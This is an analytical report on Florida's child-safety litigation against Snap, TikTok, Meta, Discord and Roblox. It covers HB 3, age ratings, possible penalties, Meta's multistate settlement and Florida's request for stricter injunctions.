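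The appeal took more than a year. In February 2026, Snap argued that children have a right to speak online about matters of public importance (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Social Media Ban Violates Teens' Rights, 11th Circ. Told*). At a hearing on 10 March, Florida's lawyers accused the company of trying to use advertisements to claim federal-officer status (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Asks 11th Circ. To Send Snap Suit Back To State Court*). The judges were sceptical of Snap's position, according to Hughes (2026, *US appeals court skeptical Snapchat can change venue*).

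Snap still had some reason to hope, because the Eleventh Circuit later accepted a federal-officer argument in an Alabama town's case against the manufacturer 3M over the town's drinking water, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). But on 14 October 2026 the court sent Snap's case back to state court, almost 17 months after Snap had moved it to federal court.

On the same day, the court vacated the June 2025 injunction that Walker had relied on when he refused to order Snap to comply. This strengthens Florida's position if it seeks a new temporary injunction in Santa Rosa County. Snap can still argue that HB 3 is unconstitutional as applied to Snapchat, a narrower claim than the trade associations' challenge to the whole law.

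### How TikTok signs up teenagers

On 15 June 2026 Florida sued TikTok in St. Lucie County. It described the platform in much the same terms as Snapchat, but alleged that TikTok has all five addictive features. It also alleged that more than 10% of TikTok's daily users under 16 average at least two hours a day on it. The public complaint gives no exact figure or source for this claim, and Florida does not cite an admission like the Snap executive's.

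A new TikTok user must enter a birthday and can open a regular account if that date makes them at least 13. TikTok does not ask for a parent's consent, even if the user enters an age of 14 or 15, according to *Office of the Attorney General v. TikTok Inc* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Florida argues that TikTok therefore knows which users have identified themselves as minors. If the state proves this account of the sign-up process, it will have direct evidence that TikTok knew these users' stated ages. It would be harder to prove that TikTok knew the age of a child who entered a false adult age.

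Florida sued six companies over TikTok, including its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and a joint venture set up in January 2026 to run parts of the US business. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, which took over content moderation and safety policy in the United States. Florida says the venture continues the same business and wants all six held jointly liable, which would let it collect the full amount from any of them. If the court treats the venture as separate, it may have to divide responsibility between the periods before and after the venture took over.

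### The age rating and the test accounts

TikTok also described its mature content to Apple as "infrequent/mild" and received a 12+ rating. When Apple changed its system in late 2025, TikTok chose "infrequent" for the same four categories and moved to 13+. Florida says an accurate rating would have been 17+ under the old system and 16+ or 18+ under the new one. Parents can set a child's phone to block apps rated above a chosen age, so a rating that is too low lets the app through without the parent reading its description.

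Under Apple's new definitions, Florida's claim that TikTok chose the wrong age rating depends more on what its investigators found about sexual content and drug references than on profanity. Frequent sexual content or drug references would call for an 18+ rating, while an app with frequent profanity can still qualify for 13+. Frequent profanity could still show that the label "infrequent" was false.

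The state says that accounts registered to 13-year-olds received sexual content, drug references and other mature material in the main feed without searching for it. It also says that typing a few letters into the search bar brings up suggestions that lead to more. In one test, a search for a slang term for oral sex returned sexual videos, some featuring people Florida describes as underage. The state redacted many passages about app content, so the public version contains less of the evidence than the judge will see.

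Florida also says the parental tools do not work as TikTok describes. TikTok tells users that they should not see mature themes in Restricted Mode, but the Florida Attorney General's Office says they still do, even when logged in as 13-year-olds. Family Pairing, which links a parent's account to a teenager's, requires the parent to install TikTok, and Florida says a teenager can get around it by logging out or switching accounts. The state also says young users have been able to reach pornography through the app's built-in browser, even when the phone's parental controls would have blocked it elsewhere.

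### Addictive design and public nuisance

In the TikTok case, Florida quotes the company's internal documents about compulsive use. According to one, young users have "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". According to another, notifications are a way "to encourage users to open the App more and stay longer". Florida contrasts these documents with a 2023 interview in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, denied that the company's goal was to maximise the time users spent on the app.

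These documents could help show that TikTok knew about a risk and played it down, but they do not show how many children in Florida became addicted. Florida also cites a TikTok figure that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 were on the platform between midnight and 5 a.m. in 2022. It does not say in the complaint how often they did this, so the figure could include children who stayed up once during a holiday as well as those who lost sleep every school night.

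Unlike the Snap complaint, the TikTok complaint includes a public nuisance claim under Florida's nuisance statutes and the common law. Florida argues that TikTok harms public health by encouraging compulsive use and showing children videos about drugs, self-harm and eating disorders. This claim does not require the state to prove that a user was under 16 or that a parent believed a false statement. But a court would have to treat harm from an app as a nuisance, and Section 230 may protect TikTok because much of the alleged harm comes from videos that users made.

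In the TikTok case, the state seeks a jury trial, temporary and permanent injunctions, civil penalties under HB 3 and FDUTPA, and punitive damages. It made similar requests in the Snap case. From TikTok it also seeks triple damages, money to address the alleged nuisance, and the return of what the company gained from Florida consumers through the alleged deception.

### Why Florida adds a deception claim

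HB 3 treats a knowing or reckless breach as an unfair and deceptive practice, so it overlaps with the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). If a court struck down HB 3, or found that it did not cover an app, Florida could no longer base a claim on a breach of HB 3. The state's separate FDUTPA claim would remain because it concerns what the company told the public and how it designed the product. For example, a 13-year-old's account could be lawful even if a false app store description persuaded her father to allow it.

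In 2025, after Walker blocked HB 3, Florida's lawyers urged him to let the suit against Snap continue, according to MediaPost's *Florida Battles Snapchat Over Teen Safety*. The state could still allege that the "infrequent/mild" labels were misleading even while it could not enforce the account rules.

The deception claim also has difficulties. Florida has to show that the statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. The complaints list objectionable videos but do not report what share of all the videos shown to the test accounts were objectionable. Twenty such videos would be powerful evidence against the word "infrequent" if they appeared within an hour, but much weaker evidence if finding them took several weeks of searching.

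Florida's best answer is Apple's guideline that an app with user-made content should carry the age rating of its highest-rated content. Under that guideline, a rating can be wrong even if adult material is uncommon. But Apple wrote the guideline for developers, and breaking it does not necessarily deceive parents. The court would still have to consider how parents understand the label.

FDUTPA also covers unfair practices, and Florida uses it to challenge features such as endless scrolling. This part of the claim could also survive without HB 3, but it is more closely tied to the disputes over product design, speech and Section 230 than the claim about age labels is. FDUTPA's maximum penalty per violation is much lower than HB 3's.

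### How the penalties could reach billions

On the day he sued TikTok, Uthmeier said the company faced "potentially billions in damages" (Waagmeester, 2026, *TikTok is not complying with social media law restricting minors, state says*). At up to $50,000 per violation, 20,000 violations could bring $1 billion in penalties. Florida says TikTok has "tens of thousands" of users under 16 in the state, so his figure is mathematically possible if each unlawful account counts as one violation.

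The table shows how the total might build up. The numbers of accounts are invented, not estimates of TikTok's users.

| Invented group of accounts | Number | What Florida would need to prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Users who entered an age of 13 | 10,000 | TikTok knew the stated age and allowed the account | $500 million |
| Users who entered an age of 14 or 15, without parental consent | 30,000 | TikTok knew the stated age and did not obtain consent | $1.5 billion |
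| Under-16s who claimed to be 16 or older | 5,000 | TikTok knew they were under 16 or was reckless about it | $250 million |
| Total | 45,000 | | $2.25 billion |

The first two groups are the easiest for Florida because TikTok would have the users' stated ages in its records. For the third, the state would need evidence such as a child's stated school year, a parent's complaint, or TikTok's own classification of the user as younger, because a child's false birthday does not by itself make the company reckless. If Florida failed to prove its case for this group, the maximum in the example would fall to $2 billion.

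These totals are maximums, and a court could award far less. It would also have to decide how to count violations, since neither complaint sets out a method. Walker's injunction blocked enforcement from June to November 2025, and the court may also have to decide whether Florida can seek penalties for accounts that existed during that period. Excluding the period could reduce the number of accounts that count but would not protect a company that kept unlawful accounts open after the injunction was stayed.

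HB 3 allows punitive damages in addition to the penalties, but only for a consistent pattern of violations. A sign-up process with no parental consent step for 14- and 15-year-olds could be evidence of such a pattern.

### What the companies have changed

On 9 March 2026 Uthmeier gave companies 30 days to comply with the rules for under-14s and 60 days to comply with the rules for 14- and 15-year-olds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Has Edge in Argument to Enforce Social Media Age Rules*. The second deadline passed on 8 May, and he sued TikTok about five weeks later.

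TikTok told Waagmeester that it had been cooperating in good faith and had notified under-14s in Florida that it would suspend their accounts. It also cited more than 50 preset safety and privacy settings for teenagers. The notices are a step towards compliance, but the statement did not mention parental consent for 14- and 15-year-olds, which is a large part of Florida's case. The notices also suggest that TikTok can identify at least some under-14s. If it left their accounts open for too long, Florida could use that ability as evidence that the company knew their ages.

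TikTok has settled some private lawsuits over harm to young users, including one brought by a Kentucky school district, in which it agreed to pay $8 million, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida sues TikTok, claiming it violates state child safety law*. These settlements do not establish that the allegations in Florida's case are true. More than 25 state attorneys general have also sued the company, mostly under consumer protection laws, alleging that its design is addictive.

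Snap has responded to the Florida suit mainly by challenging HB 3 under the First Amendment. It had made some general safety changes before the suit. In 2022 it said that people could no longer add users under 18 without a certain number of friends in common, and in 2024 it announced further limits on friend requests from suspicious accounts. These changes may reduce contact with strangers, but they do not meet HB 3's requirements because they do not involve closing 13-year-olds' accounts or obtaining a parent's consent.

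When Uthmeier announced the TikTok suit, he said Meta was the only social media company actively complying with Florida's age limits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida sues TikTok for violating state law restricting minors' access to platform* (2026). His claim was that of an official suing one of Meta's competitors, not the finding of an independent audit. Four months later, he nonetheless sought tighter restrictions on Meta.

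### Whether children use the apps less

The Snap complaint cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of Floridians aged 11 to 13 had Snapchat accounts, though HB 3 bars children that young from holding accounts on covered platforms. Florida has several hundred thousand children of those ages, so the survey implies that they hold well over 100,000 Snapchat accounts. Yet Florida says in the same complaint that Snap has "tens of thousands" of users under 16 in the state. The state may have chosen a cautious figure, or many children may have given false ages.

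The survey is a useful baseline, but it predates the November 2025 stay that let Florida enforce HB 3. To measure the law's effect, researchers would have to ask children of the same ages the same questions again and compare the results with those from a state without such a law. Otherwise, a fall in Snapchat use might only mean that children had moved to another app.

Counting closed accounts would also not be enough, because a company could report thousands of suspensions while the time children spend watching its videos barely changes. A child can open a new account with a false birthday or borrow an older sibling's, and Florida says that people have at various times been able to watch TikTok without registering.

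## Meta's national settlement and Florida's request for stricter limits

Florida's case against Meta is older than its suits against Snap and TikTok. Ashley Moody, Uthmeier's predecessor, sued the company under FDUTPA before HB 3 took effect, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children while telling parents that the apps were safe. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay most other states up to $17.1 billion to end similar claims. Florida refused to join them and six weeks later asked a state court for stricter limits than the other states had accepted.

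### One dispute, two lawsuits

Moody first sued Meta in federal court, on 24 October 2023. In a 38-page complaint, she alleged violations of FDUTPA and of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on collecting data from children under 13. She asked for an injunction, civil penalties and legal fees, according to WUSF (2023). The features she challenged included infinite scrolling, auto-play video and Stories, posts that disappear after a day and so give users a reason to keep checking. According to The Capitolist's *Florida AG files lawsuit against Meta, alleges manipulative tactics*, Moody alleged that Meta knew its features deprived young people of sleep but did not disclose the harm and did little to reduce it.

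In an amended complaint, the Florida Attorney General added that Meta gives children "an easy on-ramp" to platforms that parents cannot effectively monitor. The state cited a Manatee County family who alleged in a separate court filing that their daughter was hooked soon after she started using Instagram.

On the day Moody sued, more than 30 other attorneys general filed a nearly identical joint suit in California. Their case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, who was overseeing a large group of lawsuits against social media companies. Florida's case also went to her, and Moody tried to have it returned to Florida. On 12 November 2024 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the federal court in the Middle District of Florida lacked jurisdiction over most of the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024).

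The next month Moody filed a new suit in state court in Pasco County, north of Tampa. It again accuses Meta of violating FDUTPA and asks for an injunction and civil penalties, according to Around Osceola's *Meta seeks to scuttle state's lawsuit*. Uthmeier filed his October 2026 motion in Pasco County, so it is part of this second lawsuit, not the 2023 federal case.

Meta asked the Pasco County judge, Alicia Polk, to dismiss the suit. She refused in October 2025, and in late November the company took the matter to Florida's Second District Court of Appeal (WUSF, 2025). Her refusal means only that the state's allegations could support a claim if proven.

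### What Meta promised the other states

The joint federal case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was among the expected witnesses, according to The Journal. On 26 August, the two sides announced a settlement.

The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026). Many of these governments were not part of the trial, since only 29 states had brought the federal case. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* (2026) noted that the settlement still needed Gonzalez Rogers' approval when the states announced it. The settlement does not directly affect the thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts.

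Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It would add $5 billion if other major social media companies agreed to comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed amount is about 70% of the total and is not all due at once, although WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share* described it as payable "upfront". The Capitolist (2026) reported that Meta would pay in annual instalments. If these were equal, the participating governments would together receive about $1.2 billion of the guaranteed money a year.

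The conditional $5 billion gives the states a financial reason to press TikTok and YouTube to accept similar limits. Meta also wants those platforms to accept them. According to Net Influencer, it argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

The main promises concern time. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block on overnight use, and only a parent could lift either one. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists several other changes:

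- Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours.
- Image filters that imitate cosmetic procedures are off limits to under-18s.
- An independent auditor will check compliance and may take concerns to the attorneys general.
- A court order will forbid false or misleading statements about safety features.

### Why the reported totals differ

News reports and official statements give two totals for the settlement. Georgia's attorney general put it at $17.1 billion, the sum of the guaranteed $12.1 billion and the conditional $5 billion. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) put it at "approximately $18 billion", and FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida rejects Meta's $18B settlement in federal social media safety lawsuit* at "nearly $18 billion". WUSF's *Florida taking next step against Instagram after rejecting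 nationwide settlement* (2026) used both totals without explaining the difference.

Reports also differ on the number of states. Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* counted 47, while WDBO's *‘A win for Meta’* gave $18 billion and 48 states, with only Florida and New Mexico left out. California's list of participants has 47 states and also omits Texas. A separate agreement between Texas and Meta worth a little under $1 billion would explain both the extra state and the extra money, but this is only an inference from the numbers. The $17.1 billion figure is safer to use because the payment terms add up to it.

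### Why Florida refused

Uthmeier rejected the deal on the day the states announced it. He called the sum "weak" and said Meta would not buy Florida off for "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. He correctly told CNBC that the total amounted to "a few weeks of revenue". Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so $17.1 billion is about 31 days' worth and the guaranteed part about 22 days' worth. But Meta would pay over ten years, so the cost in any one year would be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

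He also compared the deal with the 1998 tobacco settlement, which he valued at $200 billion. The comparison shows that a national settlement can be much larger, but not what the claims against Meta are worth. In the tobacco cases, the states largely sought the cost of treating sick smokers, which they could estimate from medical bills. It is much harder to estimate how much of a teenager's depression or lost sleep Instagram caused.

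He objected that the settlement's daily time limit would last only five years, whereas Florida's law is permanent. He also wanted something "more solid" to keep children off the apps at school. During school hours, the announced terms silence notifications but don't block the apps themselves.

#### What the refusal could cost

Florida gave up a guaranteed payment, although its size is uncertain. Georgia expects about $100 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida AG Rejects Meta Settlement but Takes $1.2M From Deloitte Over DEI* (2026), while California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. That is roughly $9 per resident in Georgia and $38 to $53 in California. Florida, with about 23 million people, would have received about $200 million at Georgia's rate and around $1 billion at California's. The rates may differ partly because California helped take the case to trial,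 while Georgia was not a plaintiff in it. Florida sued on its own, so it is hard to say which rate would have been closer to Florida's share.

The state also gave up promises it could have enforced. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, the settlement would change the apps for teenagers in the participating jurisdictions. Meta may make the same changes in Florida to avoid running a separate version there. Even if it does, Florida could not ask a court to enforce the settlement, and the auditor would not have to report to Uthmeier.

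Net Influencer reported that a mother in New Port Richey, in Pasco County, supported his decision. Her 16-year-old son died in 2019, and she sued Meta and Snap in 2022. Her case is still active.

### New Mexico's route

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement after winning its own case against Meta. In March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay the state $375 million in civil penalties. On 30 April Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, asked the court to order broad changes to how Meta's platforms treat children. Meta responded by threatening to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from New Mexico, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico*.

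In early August, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered new safeguards for children. He compared Meta's platforms to factories, with psychological harm to young users as the pollution, according to WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). WDBO reported that New Mexico won another $567 million at this stage, for a total of $942 million. That is more than nine times Georgia's share, although New Mexico has about a fifth of Georgia's population.

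Uthmeier has used the New Mexico result to argue that Florida can do better at trial, and it shows that a state acting alone can win both money and changes to the apps. But New Mexico's judge ordered the changes after a jury had heard the evidence, and Florida wants its order before any trial. The pollution comparison may also help Florida less against Meta than against TikTok. Pollution is a classic public nuisance, which Florida pleads against TikTok, while its Pasco County suit against Meta rests on consumer protection law.

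### The requests in the October motion

Uthmeier's motion is 85 pages long, according to MediaPost's *Florida Seeks New Restrictions On Meta Teen Accounts* (2026). The table compares the motion's main requests with the closest terms of the settlement. The row on school and night hours relies on Uthmeier's description of the motion, which WFTV quoted.

| Subject | What Florida requests | What Meta agreed with the other states |
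|---|---|---|
| Youngest users | No Florida users under 14 on Facebook or Instagram | Measures to find and remove children under 13 |
| Age checks | Age verification | "Robust age assurance" to detect users under 18 and under 13 |
| Daily use | Two hours for teenagers across all Meta's apps | Two hours by default for under-18s unless a parent lifts the limit; one hour if rivals accept similar terms |
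| School and night | Meta to leave children alone while they are in school or asleep | Block from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts it, widening to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals accept similar terms; notifications off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Addictive features | Turn off features that addict teenagers | No displayed counts of likes; auto-play off by default; prompts about time spent; the option of a feed that is not personalised |
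| Direct messages | No messaging for teenagers who have reached the daily limit | No matching term announced |
| Advertising | No third-party advertisements to under-18s | No matching term announced |

For the youngest users, the practical difference between the settlement and Florida's request is the treatment of 13-year-olds. HB 3 already bars them from having accounts on the platforms it covers, but a court order would add the risk of being held in contempt for disobeying it. Florida brought the Pasco County suit under FDUTPA, before HB 3 took effect. Unless the state has since added an HB 3 claim, it will have to explain why removing 13-year-olds is a suitable remedy for unfair or deceptive conduct.

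"Age assurance" is a broader term than age verification because it can include estimating a user's age from a face scan or from behaviour on the app, as well as checking a document. The difference between the two sides therefore depends on which methods Florida would accept. If Florida insisted on identity documents for everyone, the order would revive the privacy objections that the trade associations raised to HB 3.

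Florida's two-hour limit is probably stricter than the two-hour limit in the settlement. It applies to combined time across all of Meta's apps, so a 16-year-old who had spent 90 minutes on Instagram would have half an hour left for the others. If the limit includes WhatsApp, it would cover a service used mainly for private messages, whereas HB 3 exempts services that offer only email or direct messaging. The limit would also apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, whose accounts HB 3 does not restrict.

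The request on direct messages follows from the time limit, because a teenager who could keep chatting after two hours would have a reason to stay in the app. Uthmeier has also mentioned "predators in DMs" as one of the harms that Meta's own research found. A two-hour cut-off is weak protection against predators, because an adult stranger could still send messages during those two hours. It would also prevent a teenager who had used up her time from messaging her mother. Limits on who may contact a teenager would address the danger more directly.

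Florida's proposed ban on third-party advertisements goes well beyond anything the other states announced. It would remove most of the money Meta makes from showing posts to teenagers in Florida, and much of its incentive to keep them scrolling. This fits the state's theory that the company designed the apps to profit from children's attention. The ban would also stop advertisements that have nothing to do with addiction, such as those for a summer camp or a college.

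### Whether the settlement proves Florida's point

Florida argues that the $17.1 billion settlement shows Meta can verify ages and curb addictive features, according to Law360. This argument is reasonable on feasibility, because Meta has promised a default two-hour limit in 47 states and can hardly claim in a Florida court that it is unable to build one. The settlement also weakens any claim that such limits would ruin Meta's business.

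The argument does not apply to every request. Meta has not agreed to stop showing advertisements to teenagers or to cut off their messages, so the settlement is no evidence that it could do either at a bearable cost. The shared terms also differ. Meta accepted the one-hour limit and the longer night block only if its rivals do the same, which suggests that it fears losing users if it acts alone. A Florida order would bind Meta but not TikTok or YouTube.

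The settlement also does not prove that Meta broke the law. Companies settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and this agreement benefited Meta by ending the other states' claims. Florida's evidence code generally bars using a compromise to prove liability for a disputed claim, so the state can use the settlement only for another purpose, such as showing what is technically possible.

### The four-part test

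To get a temporary injunction under Florida law, a party must show a substantial likelihood of success on the merits, irreparable harm, no adequate remedy at law (usually money) and a benefit to the public interest. The federal test is similar. In a case over an earlier Florida social media law, the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida also began its analysis with likely success and irreparable injury. Federal judges then weigh the harm to each side, which is not listed as a separate requirement in Florida's test. Uthmeier's request for limits on OpenAI before trial must meet the same Florida test.

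Feasibility helps Florida least in showing that it is likely to succeed. For that, the state needs evidence that Meta's statements about safety were likely to mislead parents, or that its design was unfair. Uthmeier says Meta's own research found that the harms included anxiety, depression and eating disorders. The deception claim could be strong if Florida can show that a specific reassurance contradicted an internal finding. State courts elsewhere have accepted such claims before trial. In July 2026, a Nevada court issued a preliminary injunction after finding it reasonably likely that Meta had misled users about the safety of encryption in Messenger, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026).

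Even a strong deception claim would not automatically justify everything Florida wants, because the natural remedy for a misleading statement is to stop making it or to disclose the truth. To win a ban on auto-play or advertising, Florida has to argue that the design itself is unfair, which raises harder questions about speech and Section 230.

The First Amendment could also be a greater obstacle here than it was for HB 3. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center*, a 1994 case from Florida, the US Supreme Court held that a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. This test is stricter than the intermediate scrutiny that applies to content-neutral laws. The October ruling on HB 3 therefore does not establish that a court may impose a time limit on 17-year-olds.

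**Irreparable harm.** A teenager who develops an eating disorder cannot get those years back, and Florida appeals courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a public body sues to enforce the law. But the state first sued in 2023, brought the Pasco County case in December 2024, and did not ask for a temporary injunction until 22 months after that, so Meta can argue that the matter was not urgent. Meta can also quote Uthmeier's statement in June 2026, reported by the Washington Examiner, that it was complying with Florida's age limits. That statement particularly weakens the case for an emergency order on under-14s. If Meta brings the settlement's protections to Florida anyway, the remaining harm will be smaller.

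Florida has a good argument that it has no adequate remedy at law, because money awarded after a trial could not restore a child's lost sleep. Meta's best reply is that Florida could have had many of the protections in August by signing the settlement. Refusing the settlement does not forfeit the state's right to sue, but it makes it harder to argue that only an emergency order can protect Florida's children.

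Both sides can argue that the public interest favors them. Florida has an interest in protecting children and in making sure companies deal honestly with their parents. Meta can raise the same concerns about speech, privacy and parents' choices that the trade associations raised over HB 3. The settlement lets parents lift the daily limit and the night block. If Florida's version did not, a judge would have to ask why Florida parents should have less say than parents in Georgia.

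The parts of the motion that match the settlement therefore have the best chance of being granted, because Meta has already shown it can carry them out. A judge could approve those and refuse the rest. The ban on advertisements looks hardest to obtain before trial, since Florida would have to justify a restriction that none of the other states announced.

### Meta's answer and the court ruling of November

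Meta presents the settlement as a continuation of its existing work. The company said it was "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens" and had worked with the attorneys general to set an industry standard, according to The Journal. It pointed to "protections like Teen Accounts" when it settled a Kentucky school district's case in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

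Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024. The accounts are private by default, limit who can message the user, mute notifications overnight and remind teenagers to leave the app after an hour of use each day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta can point to these features to argue that it takes safety seriously and that Florida does not need an emergency order. But a reminder is weaker than a block, because a teenager can dismiss it and keep scrolling. The protections also depend on Instagram having the user's correct age, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 18 may never receive them.

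WORLD reported a court win for Florida on 5 November, but its headline could refer to either Meta's attempt to have the suit thrown out or the state's October motion for an injunction. Defeating Meta's attempt would let the case continue towards trial without changing anything on the apps, while winning the injunction would restrict Meta immediately. The headline alone is not enough to conclude that a judge has granted the injunction.

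## The suits against Discord and Roblox over sexual predators

Florida alleges that Discord and Roblox told parents their services were safe while adults used them to find and exploit minors. These suits focus more on whom children meet on the services, whereas the state's cases against Snap, TikTok and Meta are largely about how long children spend on an app and what it shows them.

Discord consists of "servers", group spaces for text, voice and video chat. A server may hold six classmates or many thousands of strangers who play the same game, and its members can also message one another privately. Roblox users play games that other users have built and can chat as they play. Feeds of posts matter much less on either service than on Instagram or TikTok.

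Contact sometimes begins on one service and continues on the other. In April 2025 a family in Volusia County, Florida, sued both companies. Their lawyers say that someone first contacted a girl through Roblox and then coerced her into sharing explicit material on Discord, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida family sues Roblox, Discord after alleged online exploitation*. In a case like this, Roblox may have the record of the first meeting and Discord the record of what followed. Florida has sued the two companies separately, ten months apart. Florida juries in negligence cases can generally assign part of the fault to a company that is not a defendant, so each company has a reason to blame the other.

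### Florida's case against Discord

When Uthmeier opened his civil investigation of Discord in March 2026, he said that many of Florida's criminal investigations into online predators "lead to one place: Discord" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Discord over Child Safety Concerns*). According to the office, its Consumer Protection Division issued a subpoena for marketing that presented the platform as safe for children, complaints of exploitation and Discord's responses to them, descriptions of its age checks and parental controls, and data on how many children use it. The marketing could support a deception claim, and the complaints and responses could show what Discord knew and whether it took reasonable care.

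The state sued on 15 October. Discord had 90 million daily users in 2025, according to company figures cited by Rohrer. *A hotbed for predatory and exploitative activities* (Kerr, 2026) takes its title from Florida's description of the platform and reports the state's claim that Discord intentionally markets itself to children. Discord's rules bar under-13s but allow teenagers, so advertising to a 15-year-old does not break them. The allegation matters more for negligence, because a company that invites children onto its service has good reason to expect predators to follow.

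To support its deception, negligence and nuisance claims, Florida objects in particular to Discord's age verification and its statements about child safety, McConvey reported. Gay (2026) reports in *Florida sues Discord over child safety violations* that the state also accuses the company of failing to enforce safety measures. If Discord promised parents that it enforced a rule but rarely did, the same facts could support both the deception and negligence claims.

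Negligence is harder to prove. Florida courts usually hold a business responsible for a stranger's crime only if the business had a special relationship with the victim or its own conduct created a foreseeable risk. The right to sue for negligence also normally belongs to the injured person, so the state will have to show that it suffered a loss itself or has authority to sue for others.

Florida cites eight incidents since 2022 in which adults sexually exploited minors through Discord, according to CBS News' *Florida sues Discord over child safety, seeks fines for each violation*. If Discord knew about the earlier incidents, they would help show that it could have foreseen the later ones. They support the nuisance claim less strongly, because it requires harm to the public at large. To show that harm, Florida needs evidence of how common such incidents are, which eight selected examples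 cannot provide.

Menéndez's *Depredadores en internet* reports that the state wants changes to the platform, fines and restitution. None of the reported claims relies on HB 3, so FDUTPA's usual maximum of $10,000 per violation would apply. If a court counted only the eight incidents, the maximum would be $80,000. For a large penalty, the court would have to count something else, such as each misleading statement or each Florida family that relied on one.

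Discord had not responded to the Florida suit when CBS News reported on it, but its answer to a similar suit in Texas suggests what it will argue. A Discord spokesperson said Texas's account "does not reflect the platform we have built" or the company's investments in safety, according to LegalReader's *Texas Files Lawsuit Against Discord, Accuses Platform of Enabling Predators* (2026).

### Discord's age checks

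Discord's minimum age does little if a child can enter a false birth date. Texas says Discord cannot know how many of its 200 million monthly users are teenagers, or how many are adults posing as teenagers. It also says more than 90% of users are never asked to confirm their age, according to KTBB's *Discord ordered to protect children from online predators*. A company can estimate users' ages from their activity without asking, so the 90% figure does not prove that Discord knows nothing about these users. But the estimates would have to be accurate, and adults posing as teenagers have a strong reason to behave like them.

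Discord had already built stronger protections for users in the United Kingdom, where it faced a legal deadline. There, it puts messages from strangers in a separate inbox, blocks sensitive content for teenagers, and closes adult-only spaces to anyone whose age it has not checked. In February 2026 Discord announced that it would extend protections for children worldwide, but then postponed this until the second half of the year. Florida sent its subpoena in March 2026.

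The delay gives the states a simple argument that Discord knew how to protect children and chose not to do so in the United States. A private plaintiff suing Discord and Meta goes further, alleging that Discord refused to check ages because it wanted signing up to be easy (Stan, 2026, *Discord and Meta sued as products, not as publishers*). If internal documents support this, they would help Florida show that the company put growth ahead of a known risk.

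Discord can argue that age checks carry risks. In October 2025 it disclosed that hackers who had broken into a contractor's systems might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, including some that people had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. That is a serious reason to be careful about collecting documents from millions of people, but it does much less to justify delaying the separate inbox, which Discord could give to everyone without checking IDs.

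The British measures can also miss a predator who poses as a teenager. Adults verify their age when they want to see adult content or enter adult spaces, so a predator who wants neither can skip the check and keep a teenager's settings. The measures are therefore better at keeping children away from adult material than at exposing adults who lie about their age. To expose those adults, Discord would have to check the age of anyone who wants to message a child.

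### The other states' cases against Discord

New Jersey sued Discord in April 2025, 18 months before Florida did. Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, said the company presented itself as one that "cares about safety" while deceiving young users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Jersey sues Discord, a popular chat app* (2025). The state sought an injunction, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged deception, according to State AG Report's *States Crack Down on Tech Platforms Over Child Safety*.

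New Jersey's most specific allegation concerns Safe Direct Messaging, a feature that Discord promoted as a way to scan private messages and block explicit content. The state called the feature ineffective, according to Morristown Minute's *State Sues Discord for Failing to Protect Children from Online Predators*. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2025) said that under the default setting, labelled "My friends are nice", Discord did not scan messages between friends. By default, anyone on the app could also send a child a friend request, so an adult could send unscanned messages to any child who accepted. New Jersey also objected that people could hold several accounts, which helps banned users return.

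Three more states sued in the two months from May 2026. Nevada criticised Discord for its lack of age verification, its "hands-off approach" to moderation and its refusal to limit contact between children and adult strangers, according to *Attorney General Ford Sues Online Platform Discord* (Nevada Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Nevada sues Discord over online sexual predator concerns* reported that the state also argues that each failure to enforce the minimum age broke Nevada's consumer protection law. If Florida adopted that theory, it could reach a large number of violations.

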